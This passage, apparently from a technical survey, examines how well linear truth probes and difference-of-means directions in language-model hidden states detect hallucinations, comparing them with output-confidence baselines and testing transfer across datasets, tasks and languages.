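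The comparison also favours the baseline in some ways. A lettered prompt shows the model all the options at once, whereas the direction scores each candidate separately. A direction fitted to hidden states from the lettered prompt might do better. Using the best of several lettered outputs also slightly favours the baseline. The result shows that the fifty-question direction is no evidence of unexpressed knowledge on these benchmarks, but it doesn't rule out such knowledge in hidden states.

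TruthfulQA was the exception. The models may repeat popular misconceptions even though their hidden states distinguish these from the truth, which is the explanation Armstrong and colleagues gave in the first version. Or the direction, fitted to fifty labelled questions, may reflect what a correct answer looks like in this benchmark. The text-similarity score of 0.69 in *PARALLAX* suggests that wording helps at least a little. Training a word-count classifier on the same fifty questions, or giving the model a few of them as examples in the prompt, would show how much. Without such a test, I would not treat the TruthfulQA result as proof of hidden knowledge.

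The first version also tested the direction as a detector on 1,999 question-answer pairs. Its AUROC of 0.693 beat the 0.578 of cloze scoring, but the scores of correct and wrong answers overlapped heavily. The ARC direction was also used to choose among five answers that a model generated to each TriviaQA question. Accuracy was 35.3%, slightly below the 36.0% from always taking the model's default answer, although picking a correct answer whenever there was one would have reached 46.7%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to format, since the direction came from short, tidy answers and the generated ones were often full sentences. Differences between the benchmarks' directions may also have contributed.

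### Does this contradict research on hidden knowledge?

A 2025 study of hidden knowledge found that three open-weight models had more factual knowledge internally than they expressed, with an average relative gap of 40%. This seems to contradict the earlier finding, but the two are easier to reconcile when we compare what each one measures.

In the 2025 study, knowledge of a question is the share of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer scores higher. Knowledge is external if the score comes from the model's output probabilities and internal if it comes from its intermediate computations. Suppose a question has two correct answers and five wrong ones, which makes ten pairs. If the output probabilities order five pairs correctly and the internal score orders seven correctly, external knowledge is 0.5, internal knowledge is 0.7 and the relative gap is 40%.

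This measure gives credit for partly correct rankings. If a question has one correct answer and three wrong ones, ranking the correct answer second gets two of the three pairs right. In the multiple-choice tests by Armstrong and colleagues, that ranking would count as a mistake. A large gap on pairs can therefore occur alongside a small gap in accuracy.

The question format also differs. The 2025 study asked models to answer from memory, without options. In some cases, a model's internal score ranked the answers to a question perfectly, yet the model didn't produce a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. A lettered question would include the correct answer among its options, and the model might then choose it. If it did, the model would have hidden knowledge by the 2025 definition but not by the standard of the lettered baseline.

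So the studies don't conflict. A probe may help when a model fails to produce an answer it could recognise, while the same probe may add nothing when the model is given a list of options. The first situation is more common in hallucination detection, since users rarely list candidate answers. But the right baseline is then the model's best judgement of its own finished answer, for example when asked whether it is true.

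Labels further complicate the comparison because they give a probe information that an ordinary prompt lacks. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a linear model with a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics from hidden states more accurately than the language model did in text, particularly for less common statistics. The labels may have taught the linear model to infer a figure from related information, such as how rich a region is, even if the language model never stored that figure. But labels for the target statistic can't fully explain this advantage, because the method also beat the text answers when it was trained only on other statistics.

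### Removing the direction

None of the checks so far shows whether the model uses the direction. One way to find out is to remove it from the hidden states while the model runs. If u is the direction scaled to length 1, removal replaces each hidden state h with

h − (h·u)u.

For example, with u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (3, 1, 2), the score is 2.6. Subtracting 2.6u leaves (1.44, −1.08, 2), which has a score of 0. The rest of the network then continues from the altered hidden state.

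Lee and colleagues removed the difference of means from stored hidden states, which tested only what a refitted probe could still find. Removing a direction while the model is running tests whether the model's answers depend on that direction.

A recent experiment suggests that truth probes may track a model's answers without measuring what produces them. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, told Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then called 41% to 89% of the falsehoods believed in 1500 true, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. Truth probes also shifted towards "true" on the same statements. These two results alone don't establish that the persona changed the answers by changing what the models represented as true.

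Removing the truth directions, however, reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%. If a persona raised the share of endorsed falsehoods from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction in that effect would lower the share only to about 57%. Ghosh also fitted a probe at the position where the model generates its answer. Its readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. The results were similar when the models wrote full sentences and when light fine-tuning, rather than a prompt, produced the persona.

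The high correlation and the small effect are compatible. A probe can detect a by-product of whatever determines the answer, and changing that by-product wouldn't change the answer. The model might also compute the same answer in several ways, so that removing one changes little, or later layers might restore what was removed earlier. Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect but less sure of the mechanism. Ghosh tested only linear probes, so a nonlinear representation of truth could still have a causal role.

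A companion study, *when role playing do models believe what they say*, compares statements that people of a persona's era believed with statements on the same topics that those people would have rejected. Both kinds are false today, so only the persona's likely endorsement varies. Others could use the same comparison to check a direction. If a direction scores the two kinds differently under the persona, it is tracking what the persona would say. That would be a serious weakness in a hallucination detector, which has to flag a falsehood no matter how readily the model asserts it in a given role.

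A direction that fails the removal test can still be a good detector, as long as the by-product it measures continues to occur with errors. This correlation may not hold in a new setting, because nothing in the model's processing guarantees it.

### Steering

Lee and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B with the difference of means at layer 18, trying several strengths on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. Strengthening the hallucination direction made the answers less truthful, and projecting it away made them more truthful. They compared these changes with the effect of ten random directions.

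The improvement in accuracy is more informative than the decline. Almost any large disturbance can make a model less accurate, but an improvement is harder to explain as damage. It suggests that the direction has some connection with how the model chooses an answer.

But random directions are a weak control, because hidden states vary far more along some directions than others. The difference of means accounted for up to 3% of the total variance, while an average direction in this model's 3,584-dimensional hidden states accounts for about 0.03%. Adding a random direction may have little effect merely because the model makes little use of it. A better control is to shuffle the labels, compute a new difference of means, and scale it to the same length as the real one. This gives directions that reflect how the data vary. Ten controls are also few, since p would be 1/11, or about 0.09, even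 if the real direction had a larger effect than all ten.

The steering test used questions from TruthfulQA, the same benchmark used to find the direction, so its results could also depend on wording. If false answers in TruthfulQA share a style, steering away from that style would raise the score without making the model more truthful in general. Testing the steered model on questions from another source, and on answers it writes freely, would help show whether steering improves truthfulness or only changes style.

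## Testing a direction on new datasets and tasks

Users will ask questions unlike those in a hallucination detector's calibration set. Researchers therefore test a direction by fitting it on one dataset and applying it unchanged to another. Published results range from almost no loss in performance to chance-level AUROC. Differences between the datasets and in how researchers measure transfer both explain much of this range.

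### The transfer grid

The usual test takes several datasets, fits a direction on each, and scores every direction on every dataset's test answers. The AUROCs form a grid, such as this invented one:

| | Tested on trivia | Tested on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted on trivia | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Fitted on arithmetic | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Output confidence, no fitting | 0.75 | 0.71 |

The numbers in each column come from the same test answers, so we can compare them directly. On arithmetic, the trivia direction reaches 0.62 and a direction fitted on arithmetic reaches 0.92. The trivia direction therefore achieves 29% of the arithmetic direction's gain over chance (0.12 out of 0.42). The model's output confidence, which needs no labels, also does better than the trivia direction, so someone with only trivia labels should get better results on arithmetic from output confidence. A study that compared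 0.62 only with 0.5 would report successful transfer.

The test is realistic only if it uses no labels from the target dataset before final scoring. Using target labels to choose the layer or token breaks this rule. So does reporting the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, which turns a 0.3 into a 0.7. A user without target labels wouldn't know to reverse the detector.

Pooling several tasks into one test set can be even more misleading. RAGTruth contains three tasks: answering questions, summarising, and turning structured data into text. Human annotators found hallucinations in 86% of LLaMA-2-7B's data-to-text outputs, 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested a classifier that flags all data-to-text outputs and only those. Its AUROC on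 the pooled test set was 0.71. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier had 0.70, and two versions of ReDeEP, a more elaborate method that uses attention and other internal measurements, had 0.73 and 0.75. On data-to-text outputs alone, the first version of ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.40. The pooled scores mostly reflected how well a detector recognised the task, which a linear probe could do perfectly from a single hidden state.

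A good AUROC on a new dataset also doesn't mean the old cut-off works there. Suppose correct answers score about 0 and hallucinated ones about 2 on the first dataset, and the cut-off is 1. If the scores on the second dataset are about 5 and 7, the AUROC stays the same but the detector flags every answer. Such shifts are likely. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, plotted hidden states from seven datasets and found that most tasks formed separate clusters, and that right and wrong answers differed much less than the tasks did. They then trained probes on six datasets and used them to accept or reject answers from the seventh. On average the probes accepted 34% of the wrong answers, but in the worst fifth of cases they accepted at least 69%.

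### What changes from one dataset to the next

Two datasets can differ in topic, language, answer format, task and kind of hallucination. When a direction fails on a new dataset, the AUROC doesn't show which difference was responsible.

Changing only the topic seems to hurt a direction's performance the least. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier worked on topics it had not seen, and directions from two halves of TruthfulQA with no shared question categories had a cosine similarity of 0.85. The answer format can also change, depending on whether the model reads a full statement, picks a lettered option or writes freely. Armstrong and colleagues attributed their science-question direction's poor results on generated trivia answers to answer format. A new task, such as arithmetic instead of trivia, may require different processing in the model, and a new kind of hallucination can change the labels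 themselves. The source of the text matters too, since a paired direction failed on a model's own answers.

Most published tests change several of these at once. Tests that hold most of them fixed are rarer and easier to interpret.

### Facts, common sense and arithmetic

Orgad and colleagues ran one of the broadest sets of transfer tests, covering ten datasets and four models. The models wrote all the answers themselves. Most datasets had about 10,000 training answers, so a shortage of labels is unlikely to explain poor transfer.

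Orgad and colleagues compared the probes for Mistral-7b-instruct with a simple confidence score, the lowest logit among the tokens of the exact answer. (A logit is the raw number that a model converts into a token's probability.) Few transferred probes had a higher AUROC than this score, so the fact that most AUROCs in the grid were above 0.5 is weaker evidence for a general truth signal than it first looked. The table shows how much the confidence score's AUROC varied across eight of the datasets, next to the AUROC of a probe fitted on the same dataset.

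| Dataset | What the model has to do | Confidence score | Probe fitted on this dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Answer quiz questions | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| HotpotQA | Combine several facts | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Movies | Name the actor in a role | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Mathematics | Solve word problems | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | Judge whether a review is positive | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Winobias | Identify whom a pronoun refers to | 0.53 | 0.92 |
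| Winogrande | Identify what a pronoun refers to | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| NLI | Judge whether one sentence follows from another | 0.54 | 0.93 |

A transferred probe with an AUROC of 0.70 would be a clear success on Winobias but useless on film reviews, where the confidence score already reaches 0.87. So a single threshold for "successful transfer" doesn't work across datasets.

Some probes transferred well among datasets that test factual recall (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Movies) and among those that test common-sense reasoning (Winobias, Winogrande and NLI). Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several truthfulness signals, each tied to a skill, and no universal one. They could not explain why transfer between TriviaQA and mathematics was asymmetric.

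They chose the token and layer that worked best on the target dataset, and they counted reversed rankings as successes. Both choices favoured transfer, but the probes still rarely beat the confidence score, which makes the negative result more convincing.

However, the subtraction doesn't show that the transferred probes contain only confidence information, because two scores can have the same AUROC and make different mistakes. Settling this would require combining the probe with the confidence score and checking whether the AUROC rises. If it does, something beyond confidence has transferred, even when the probe alone is no better than the confidence score.

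Azizian and colleagues found a similar pattern with seven datasets and three newer models. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, probes transferred among TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, which ask general factual questions. Probes for two sets of mathematical word problems did not transfer to these factual datasets, nor did a probe for BioASQ, a set of biology questions. A difference in skill doesn't easily explain the biology result, because answering biology questions also depends largely on factual knowledge. The main experiments used the last layer, but probes from three quarters of the way through the model gave similar results.

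### Answers that should follow a document

Dubanowska and colleagues tested whether detectors of unsupported answers transfer from RAGTruth to SQuAD, a dataset of questions about supplied passages. They used LLaMA-2-7B and five methods, including logistic regression and a version of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier. On RAGTruth, logistic regression scored 0.64 to 0.69 on the individual tasks. On SQuAD, no method scored above 0.56, whichever RAGTruth task it was trained on. They conclude that generalisation to new data is "currently out of reach".

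The figures for logistic regression may exaggerate the failure. Its reported AUROC and recall are almost identical on SQuAD, as happens when AUROC is calculated from yes-or-no predictions instead of scores. That calculation gives about 0.5 whenever a shifted cut-off puts nearly all answers in one class, even if the ranking is still good. The low F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) suggest that this happened. The AUROC for the version of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier must have been calculated from scores, because it differs from 0.5 even where the classifier flags every answer. It was between 0.44 and 0.56, so that classifier's failure seems real.

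Probes also transferred poorly between the three tasks within RAGTruth, but they were weak even on the task they were trained on. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.60 on the same task, compared with 0.45 to 0.56 across tasks. These probes used the settings that worked best on the pooled data, where a probe can do well just by recognising the task, so their layers may have been poor choices for detecting hallucinations. Judging from the reported rates, each task also had only about 150 test answers. That gives a standard error of 0.05 or more, so a result of 0.55 could easily come from a probe with a true AUROC of 0.50 or 0.60.

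ReDeEP transferred poorly even though it involves no training on hidden states. On Dolly, another dataset with supplied documents, its AUROC with LLaMA-3-8B was 0.62 when its few adjustable settings were tuned on Dolly and 0.50 when they were tuned on RAGTruth. A method that needs tuning can therefore fail to transfer for the same reason as one that needs training.

### From simple statements to questions

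The most favourable evidence comes from probes trained on simple true and false statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* first tested whether probes fitted on affirmative statements also work on their negations, which keep the facts the same but reverse the labels. A probe that only tracked word associations would rank the negated statements the wrong way round, with an AUROC below 0.5. The study counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a lenient threshold for a detector but enough to rule out such a probe.

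The study used six topics and eight Llama models. The probes succeeded on:

- no topics for Llama-2-7B and its chat version
- four topics for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, with or without instruction tuning
- five topics for Llama-3.1-70B
- all six for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B.

The type of probe made little difference in the more capable models. The study concludes that earlier failures with negation came from the models, not the probing method, and that a consistent truth direction emerges only in capable models.

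The choice of layer could explain part of this trend. The study used layer 13 of 40 for the two Llama-2-13B models. Marks and Tegmark's directions for affirmative and negated statements aligned only in later layers, so the smaller models might have had more successes at a later layer. All eight models also belong to one family, in which size, training data and release date change together.

The study then trained probes on all the statements, including negated ones, and applied them to question answering with Llama-3.1-8B. The tests included exam questions from 57 subjects (MMLU), the model's own answers to TriviaQA, and tasks where the truth depends on a supplied text. The probes generalised to all of these, and usually did better when the prompt contained a few worked examples. On MMLU, wrong answers in some of those examples made almost no difference.

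One experiment used the probe to filter answers to TriviaQA questions, without any labels from TriviaQA. The model answered each question 20 times, and 55.3% of the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, of which 64.1% were correct, so only about 20% of the rejected answers were correct. The filter therefore removed about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones.

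On MMLU, the probes trained on statements generally had higher AUROCs than probes trained on MMLU itself, so a probe trained on the target dataset is a useful comparison but not always an upper limit. The statement probes may have done better because MMLU contains many questions that the model can't answer. The model's hidden states may not distinguish right from wrong answers to those questions, in which case the questions add noise to the training set. Simple statements about well-known facts avoid this problem.

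These results may conflict less with those of Orgad and colleagues than they seem to, because the two studies used different standards. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* compared its transferred probes with chance and did not subtract the performance of output confidence. Most results in Orgad and colleagues' grid were also above chance, and the evidence for transfer weakened only after they subtracted that performance. The TriviaQA filter might look less impressive next to one that rejects the least confident 20% of answers. The calibration sets also differed, since Orgad and colleagues did not train on simple statements.

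### The same questions in another language

*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) translated TruthfulQA into Arabic, kept the 772 questions that were still clear after translation, and collected answers in both languages from six models. GPT-4o labelled the answers. The detector was a small neural network rather than a direction. Its inputs measured how much the hidden states and attention changed between layers, and how confident the model was in each token. The results therefore concern a broader set of internal signals than directions in hidden states.

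| Model | Arabic test, fitted on Arabic | Arabic test, fitted on English | English test, fitted on English | English test, fitted on Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| SILMA-9B | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.57 |

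Transfer depended most on the model. Phi-4-mini's detector lost almost no performance between Arabic and English, whichever language it was trained on, while SILMA-9B's ranked answers slightly worse than chance both ways. Alansari and colleagues note that the two models developed mainly for Arabic, ALLaM and SILMA, transferred worst. They suggest that broader multilingual training brings the languages' internal representations closer together. This is a reasonable guess, but it rests on only six models, and Aya's large loss from Arabic to English doesn't fit it well.

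The detectors also used unlabelled answers in the target language. Arabic tokens tend to have lower probabilities than English ones, so Alansari and colleagues rescaled the features of each language separately. This requires a collection of answers in each language, so it could not be done for a detector's first Arabic question.

Alansari and colleagues also tested transfer between the Arabic TruthfulQA and HalluScore, a separate set of Arabic questions. For four of the six models, a detector trained on TruthfulQA did better on HalluScore than one trained on HalluScore. They attribute this to cleaner training examples in TruthfulQA, but chance is also a strong possibility. Phi-4-mini improved the most, from an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.72. When trained on HalluScore, its detector got the same F1 score as it would by flagging every answer, which implies that about 197 of the 206 test answers were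 hallucinated. With only about nine correct answers, these AUROCs have standard errors of roughly 0.07 to 0.09. The published error bars are much smaller because they reflect only the variation between training runs.

### Different parts of one citation

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) varied even less in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*. They asked nine models for references on 50 computer science topics and collected about 108,000 references. They checked each one's title, authors, year, venue and DOI (a permanent identifier) against a database of publications, and used a model with web search to settle unclear cases. Two experts reviewed 200 of the labels and agreed with 93% of them.

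Chen and colleagues then fitted a linear probe for each field to the hidden states of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using only the tokens of that field. They kept all references on the same topic together in either the training set or the test set. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92 on their own fields, but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the other fields. They conclude that the model encodes errors in each field in a separate subspace.

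Differences between datasets can't explain this failure, because every field comes from the same references in the same format. The probes may instead have relied on surface features of each field. The year probe worked best at layer 2 of 64, where its AUROC was 0.83. At such an early layer, a hidden state mostly reflects the token itself. A probe could do well there by learning that some years are wrong more often than others, which wouldn't help it judge a list of authors. A baseline given only the text of each field would show how much of the AUROC comes from such patterns.

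The separation between fields also depends on the model. When Chen and colleagues repeated the test with Mistral-Small-24B, the probes still worked well on their own fields, but transfer between fields was noticeably higher. Even in the Qwen model, the fields may share some processing. Suppressing a small group of neurons linked to title errors raised title accuracy from 76.3% to 82.8% and year accuracy from 48.5% to 54.5%. This test used only about 100 references per condition, so these gains could be due to chance.

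### What the cosine between two directions shows

Many researchers say transfer fails because the directions from different datasets are nearly perpendicular. Lee and colleagues found an average cosine of about 0.12 between datasets, which is low but about nine times what they would expect from random directions.

That comparison assumes that directions are equally likely to point anywhere, but hidden states vary mostly along far fewer dimensions than they have. The earlier estimate from the TruthfulQA halves was about 200 dimensions. In a space of that size, cosines between unrelated directions would have a standard deviation of 0.07, so a cosine of 0.12 would be unremarkable. Directions computed from shuffled labels would give a better baseline, because they reflect how the hidden states vary.

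Noise in the estimates lowers the cosine as well. In the earlier example with 50 answers per class, each estimated direction had a cosine of 0.47 with the true one. Two such estimates of the *same* direction have an expected cosine of 0.47 × 0.47 ≈ 0.22. With so few labels, someone comparing estimates from two datasets could easily conclude that the datasets have different directions when they share the same one.

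The split-half check described earlier reveals this problem and also lets us correct for it. For two datasets with split-half cosines r₁ and r₂, we can estimate the cosine between the true directions as

observed cosine / √[ 2r₁/(1 + r₁) × 2r₂/(1 + r₂) ].

If the split-half cosine is 0.85 for both datasets, correcting for noise raises an observed cosine of 0.12 only to 0.13. Lee and colleagues measured 0.85 only on TruthfulQA, but their other two datasets are larger and probably no noisier. Noise therefore explains almost none of why the cosines in their study are low.

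They interpret the contrast between 0.85 and 0.12 as evidence that different kinds of hallucination have different directions. Differences in wording and labelling between the datasets could also explain it. They argue against this explanation because they split TruthfulQA by question category, which is unrelated to the prompt format. But both halves share TruthfulQA's format and style, so shared quirks would raise the cosine between them too. The split shows that the direction is stable across topics, but not whether the contrast comes from different kinds of hallucination or from differences between the datasets.

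The individual cosines also don't fit the paper's interpretation well. In all three models, the two dialogue datasets, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial, had the lowest cosine (0.075 to 0.098), and TruthfulQA was closer to each of them (0.108 to 0.154). If the type of task determined the direction, we would expect the two dialogue datasets to be the most similar.

If the noise is equal in all directions, the earlier formula Φ(s·cos/√2) converts a cosine fairly directly into a predicted AUROC for differences of means. With s = 1.52, as in the data of Lee and colleagues, the predicted AUROC is 0.55 for a cosine of 0.12, 0.70 for 0.5 and 0.77 for 0.7. So a cosine can be clearly above chance and still be too low for a useful detector.

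For trained probes, the link is much looser. Logistic regression and LDA give weight to numbers that help to cancel noise, and those numbers can differ between datasets that share the same signal. Suppose hidden states have three numbers, and in both datasets the class averages differ by (1, 0, 0). The first number has a variance of 1 and the other two have variances of 0.0625. In dataset A, the second number has a correlation of 0.8 with the first. In dataset B, the third number does. All other correlations are zero. The LDA directions are then

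- (1, −3.2, 0) for dataset A
- (1, 0, −3.2) for dataset B.

The directions from datasets A and B have a cosine of 1/(1 + 3.2²) ≈ 0.09, so they look almost perpendicular. Yet A's direction has an AUROC of 0.71 on dataset B, compared with 0.88 for B's own direction. The signal is identical in the two datasets, and the low cosine comes entirely from the noise correction. Transfer depends on how far apart the target classes are along the source direction, relative to the noise there. The transfer AUROC measures this, but the cosine between the two probes doesn't.

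The study by Azizian and colleagues shows a loose link between how well probes align and how well they transfer. Most cosines between the probes were below 0.5, though the best-aligned pair, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, exceeded 0.7. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, so the "orthogonal" in the paper's title is too strong for some of these pairs. Across 42 transfers, probes with higher cosines lost less AUROC, with a correlation of 0.59, so alignment accounted for about 35% of the variation in the loss. These transfers are not independent, because they involve only 21 different pairs of datasets. The correlation also can't establish the paper's suggestion that misalignment caused the failures. Lee and colleagues report a stronger correlation of 0.86 between cosine and transfer AUROC, but from only six transfers between three pairs of datasets.

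Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which use as few of the hidden state's numbers as possible. For most pairs of datasets, the probes had less than 15% of these numbers in common, but those for TriviaQA and Natural Questions shared more than 30%. Low overlap is weak evidence of different signals, because when many numbers carry similar information, which ones a sparse probe uses is somewhat arbitrary. Lee and colleagues saw this within a single dataset. Only four of the 20 most important numbers were the same in all five rounds of cross-validation, although any two rounds shared three quarters of their training examples.

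In a more demanding test, Azizian and colleagues used target labels to find the best combination of six directions from other datasets. It still did worse than a probe trained on the target without that restriction. They take this as direct evidence that the target direction lies outside the space spanned by the others. Part of the gap could again come from noise, because a mixture of six fixed directions has little freedom to cancel the noise in a new dataset. Comparing it with a mixture of six directions fitted to separate samples of the target dataset would show how much of the gap comes from being limited to six fixed directions.

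## Ways to improve transfer between tasks

A direction that fails on a new task may rely on features specific to the dataset it came from. Researchers have tried to reduce this dependence by mixing datasets, by asking the model about an answer before recording its hidden state, and by labelling the examples differently. These methods need no labels from the new task, unlike refitting the direction on that task, which solves a different problem from transfer.

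### Training on several datasets together

Suppose each dataset's difference of means combines a part that all datasets share with a part of its own, and that these separate parts are unrelated. Averaging the directions from m datasets keeps the shared part, while the separate parts partly cancel. If every direction has length 1 and any two have a cosine similarity of r, the average has a cosine of

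r√m / √(1 + (m − 1)r)

with the direction of a new dataset. For r = 0.12, roughly what Lee and colleagues measured between datasets, this cosine is 0.12 with one training dataset, 0.19 with three and 0.32 with 41. With s = 1.52, the formula Φ(s·cos/√2) turns these into AUROCs of 0.55, 0.58 and 0.63. For r = 0.5, the AUROCs are 0.70, 0.74 and 0.77. More examples from the same dataset wouldn't have this effect, because they leave its separate part unchanged.

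Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, collected 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task, trained a probe on 41 and tested it on the other eight. The test datasets covered three kinds of task absent from training: answering short questions, summarising, and completing a text. The probe used the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens, instead of whole hidden states. To choose the heads, they fitted a small probe to each of the 1,024 in LLaMA2-7b-chat and kept the one or two most accurate heads for each training dataset. The final probe combined the outputs of all the heads they kept.

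A logistic regression fitted to TruthfulQA alone had an accuracy of 82% on TruthfulQA but only 54% on the eight test datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Logistic regression fitted to the 41 datasets had an accuracy of 69% on the test datasets, and the difference of means had 70%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 65%. Fine-tuning the whole model on the 41 datasets gave 78%, which is 8 points higher than the better linear probe.

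Ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800, which fits the formula above. Ten per dataset is about 410 labels for fitting, but Liu and colleagues used another 100 examples per dataset to choose the heads. The labels took little effort because the datasets came with correct answers. Where a dataset had no wrong answers, the researchers usually had GPT-4 Turbo write some.

This creates a possible confound that averaging can't remove. If machine-written falsehoods share a style, the datasets have that style in common, and a probe could use it on new tasks too. Testing the probe on a model's own answers would help show whether it relies on style, because the same model would have written both the correct and the wrong answers.

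In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested joint training with fewer datasets and more models. They compared a probe fitted to TruthfulQA alone with one fitted to three datasets and tested on a fourth. The models read supplied answers. The AUROCs below are averages over SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER, a set of claims to verify.

| Model | TruthfulQA only | Three datasets |
|---|---|---|
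| GPT-2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 |

Joint training helped all the instruction-tuned models but did little for the GPT-2 models, which are smaller and not instruction-tuned. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which difference matters.

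The gains are probably smaller than the table suggests. In the paper's appendix, the TruthfulQA probe's per-dataset results for Qwen2-1.5B average 0.65, not 0.53, which would reduce the gain for that model from 0.32 to 0.20. The single training dataset was also always TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. SciQ and CommonsenseQA are both ordinary multiple-choice sets, so a probe fitted to one might do well on the other without joint training. Comparing the joint probe with the best probe trained on a single dataset would show how much the mixture contributes.

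Output confidence is again a strong baseline. Cho and colleagues asked Qwen2-7B whether each answer was true and used the probability of its reply as the score. This gave an average AUROC of 0.94 on the same three datasets, compared with 0.91 for the jointly trained probe. On TruthfulQA, the same method gave only 0.48. A transferred probe would therefore be most useful on questions like those in TruthfulQA, but the reported averages don't include transfer to TruthfulQA.

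Restricting the probe to a few directions is a simpler remedy that needs no extra data. Cho and colleagues trained probes for Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA alone, and compared one that used the full hidden states with one restricted to five PLS directions. The restriction raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.64 on SciQ, from 0.47 to 0.61 on CommonsenseQA and from 0.69 to 0.79 on FEVER. They suggest that the full probe learns details of TruthfulQA that don't apply elsewhere. This result comes from only one model, but the test is easy to repeat on another.

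### Asking about the answer first

A model's hidden state at the end of an answer helps it predict the next token, which may have little to do with whether the answer is true. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models*, therefore add a question about truth and record the hidden state after it. They call the method PRISM. It works as follows:

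1. Write a question such as "Is the above statement correct?" and have a language model produce variants. GPT-4o wrote ten.
2. Run the model on labelled statements with each variant, and compute the difference of means θ between true and false statements.
3. Calculate the share of the total variance that lies along θ, which is R = θᵀΣθ / (‖θ‖² tr Σ). Here Σ is the covariance matrix of all the statements together, and tr Σ is the sum of its variances.
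4. Choose the variant with the highest R and fit a probe to the hidden states at its last token. Use the same wording for every new statement.

Zhang and colleagues tested PRISM on Azaria and Mitchell's statements about six topics, using the last layer of LLaMA2-7B-Chat. Adding a question raised the average cosine between the directions for different topics from 0.46 to 0.79. It also raised accuracy when they trained on one topic at a time and tested on the others, from 56% to 75% for the difference of means and from 66% to 77% for Azaria and Mitchell's classifier.

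Part of the first gain may come from the cut-off. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the difference-of-means classifier labels a statement true if its score is above zero, without first subtracting the average hidden state. Zero may be a poor cut-off for scores computed this way, which would lower accuracy.

AUROC avoids this problem, and it also improved on TruthfulQA. The model wrote its own answers, which were labelled correct if they scored high enough on an automatic measure of similarity to reference answers. The questions come grouped by category, and the probes were trained on the first 20% (only about 160 labelled answers) and tested on the rest. Depending on the similarity threshold, the AUROC of the difference of means rose from between 0.53 and 0.57 to between 0.68 and 0.71.

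Transfer between grammatical forms remained difficult. After training on plain affirmative statements, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier got 49% of negated statements right without the question about truth and 73% with it, while the difference of means reached only 55%. Neither method exceeded 56% on statements joined with "or". Asking about truth therefore makes only some kinds of statement more alike in the hidden states.

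Accuracy also varies with the wording of the question, from 69% to 77% across the ten variants. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between R and accuracy, but this includes the condition without a question, which had the lowest R and the lowest accuracy. The correlation among the ten questions alone, calculated from their figures, is 0.56. R is therefore reasonable for avoiding bad wordings but doesn't reliably identify the best one.

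The extra computation is small, since the model only has to read a few more tokens. But a model that has just read a question about truth could also answer it directly. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", and called a statement true whenever "Yes" was more probable. This method was 62% accurate, well below PRISM. A model that tends to answer "Yes" would do badly by this rule, so a fairer baseline would choose the cut-off using the training topics, as the probes could.

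*Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) trains a detector so that its labels for answers agree logically with labels for the model's judgements of those answers. In tests with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, detectors were trained on three datasets and tested on a fourth. The method added modest gains to joint training. It raised the F1 score of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier by 2.6 to 4.3 points on all four datasets, while another detector improved on three and lost 1.6 points on the other.

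### Labels that answer length can't predict

Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, use a different labelling scheme to stop probes from relying on an answer's length or style. They add the word "True" or "False" to each answer and train the probe to detect whether that word matches the answer's correctness. For a question about the capital of Australia, the four classes look like this:

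| Answer | Added word | Is the answer correct? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | True | Yes | Match |
| Canberra | False | Yes | Mismatch |
| Sydney | True | No | Mismatch |
| Sydney | False | No | Match |

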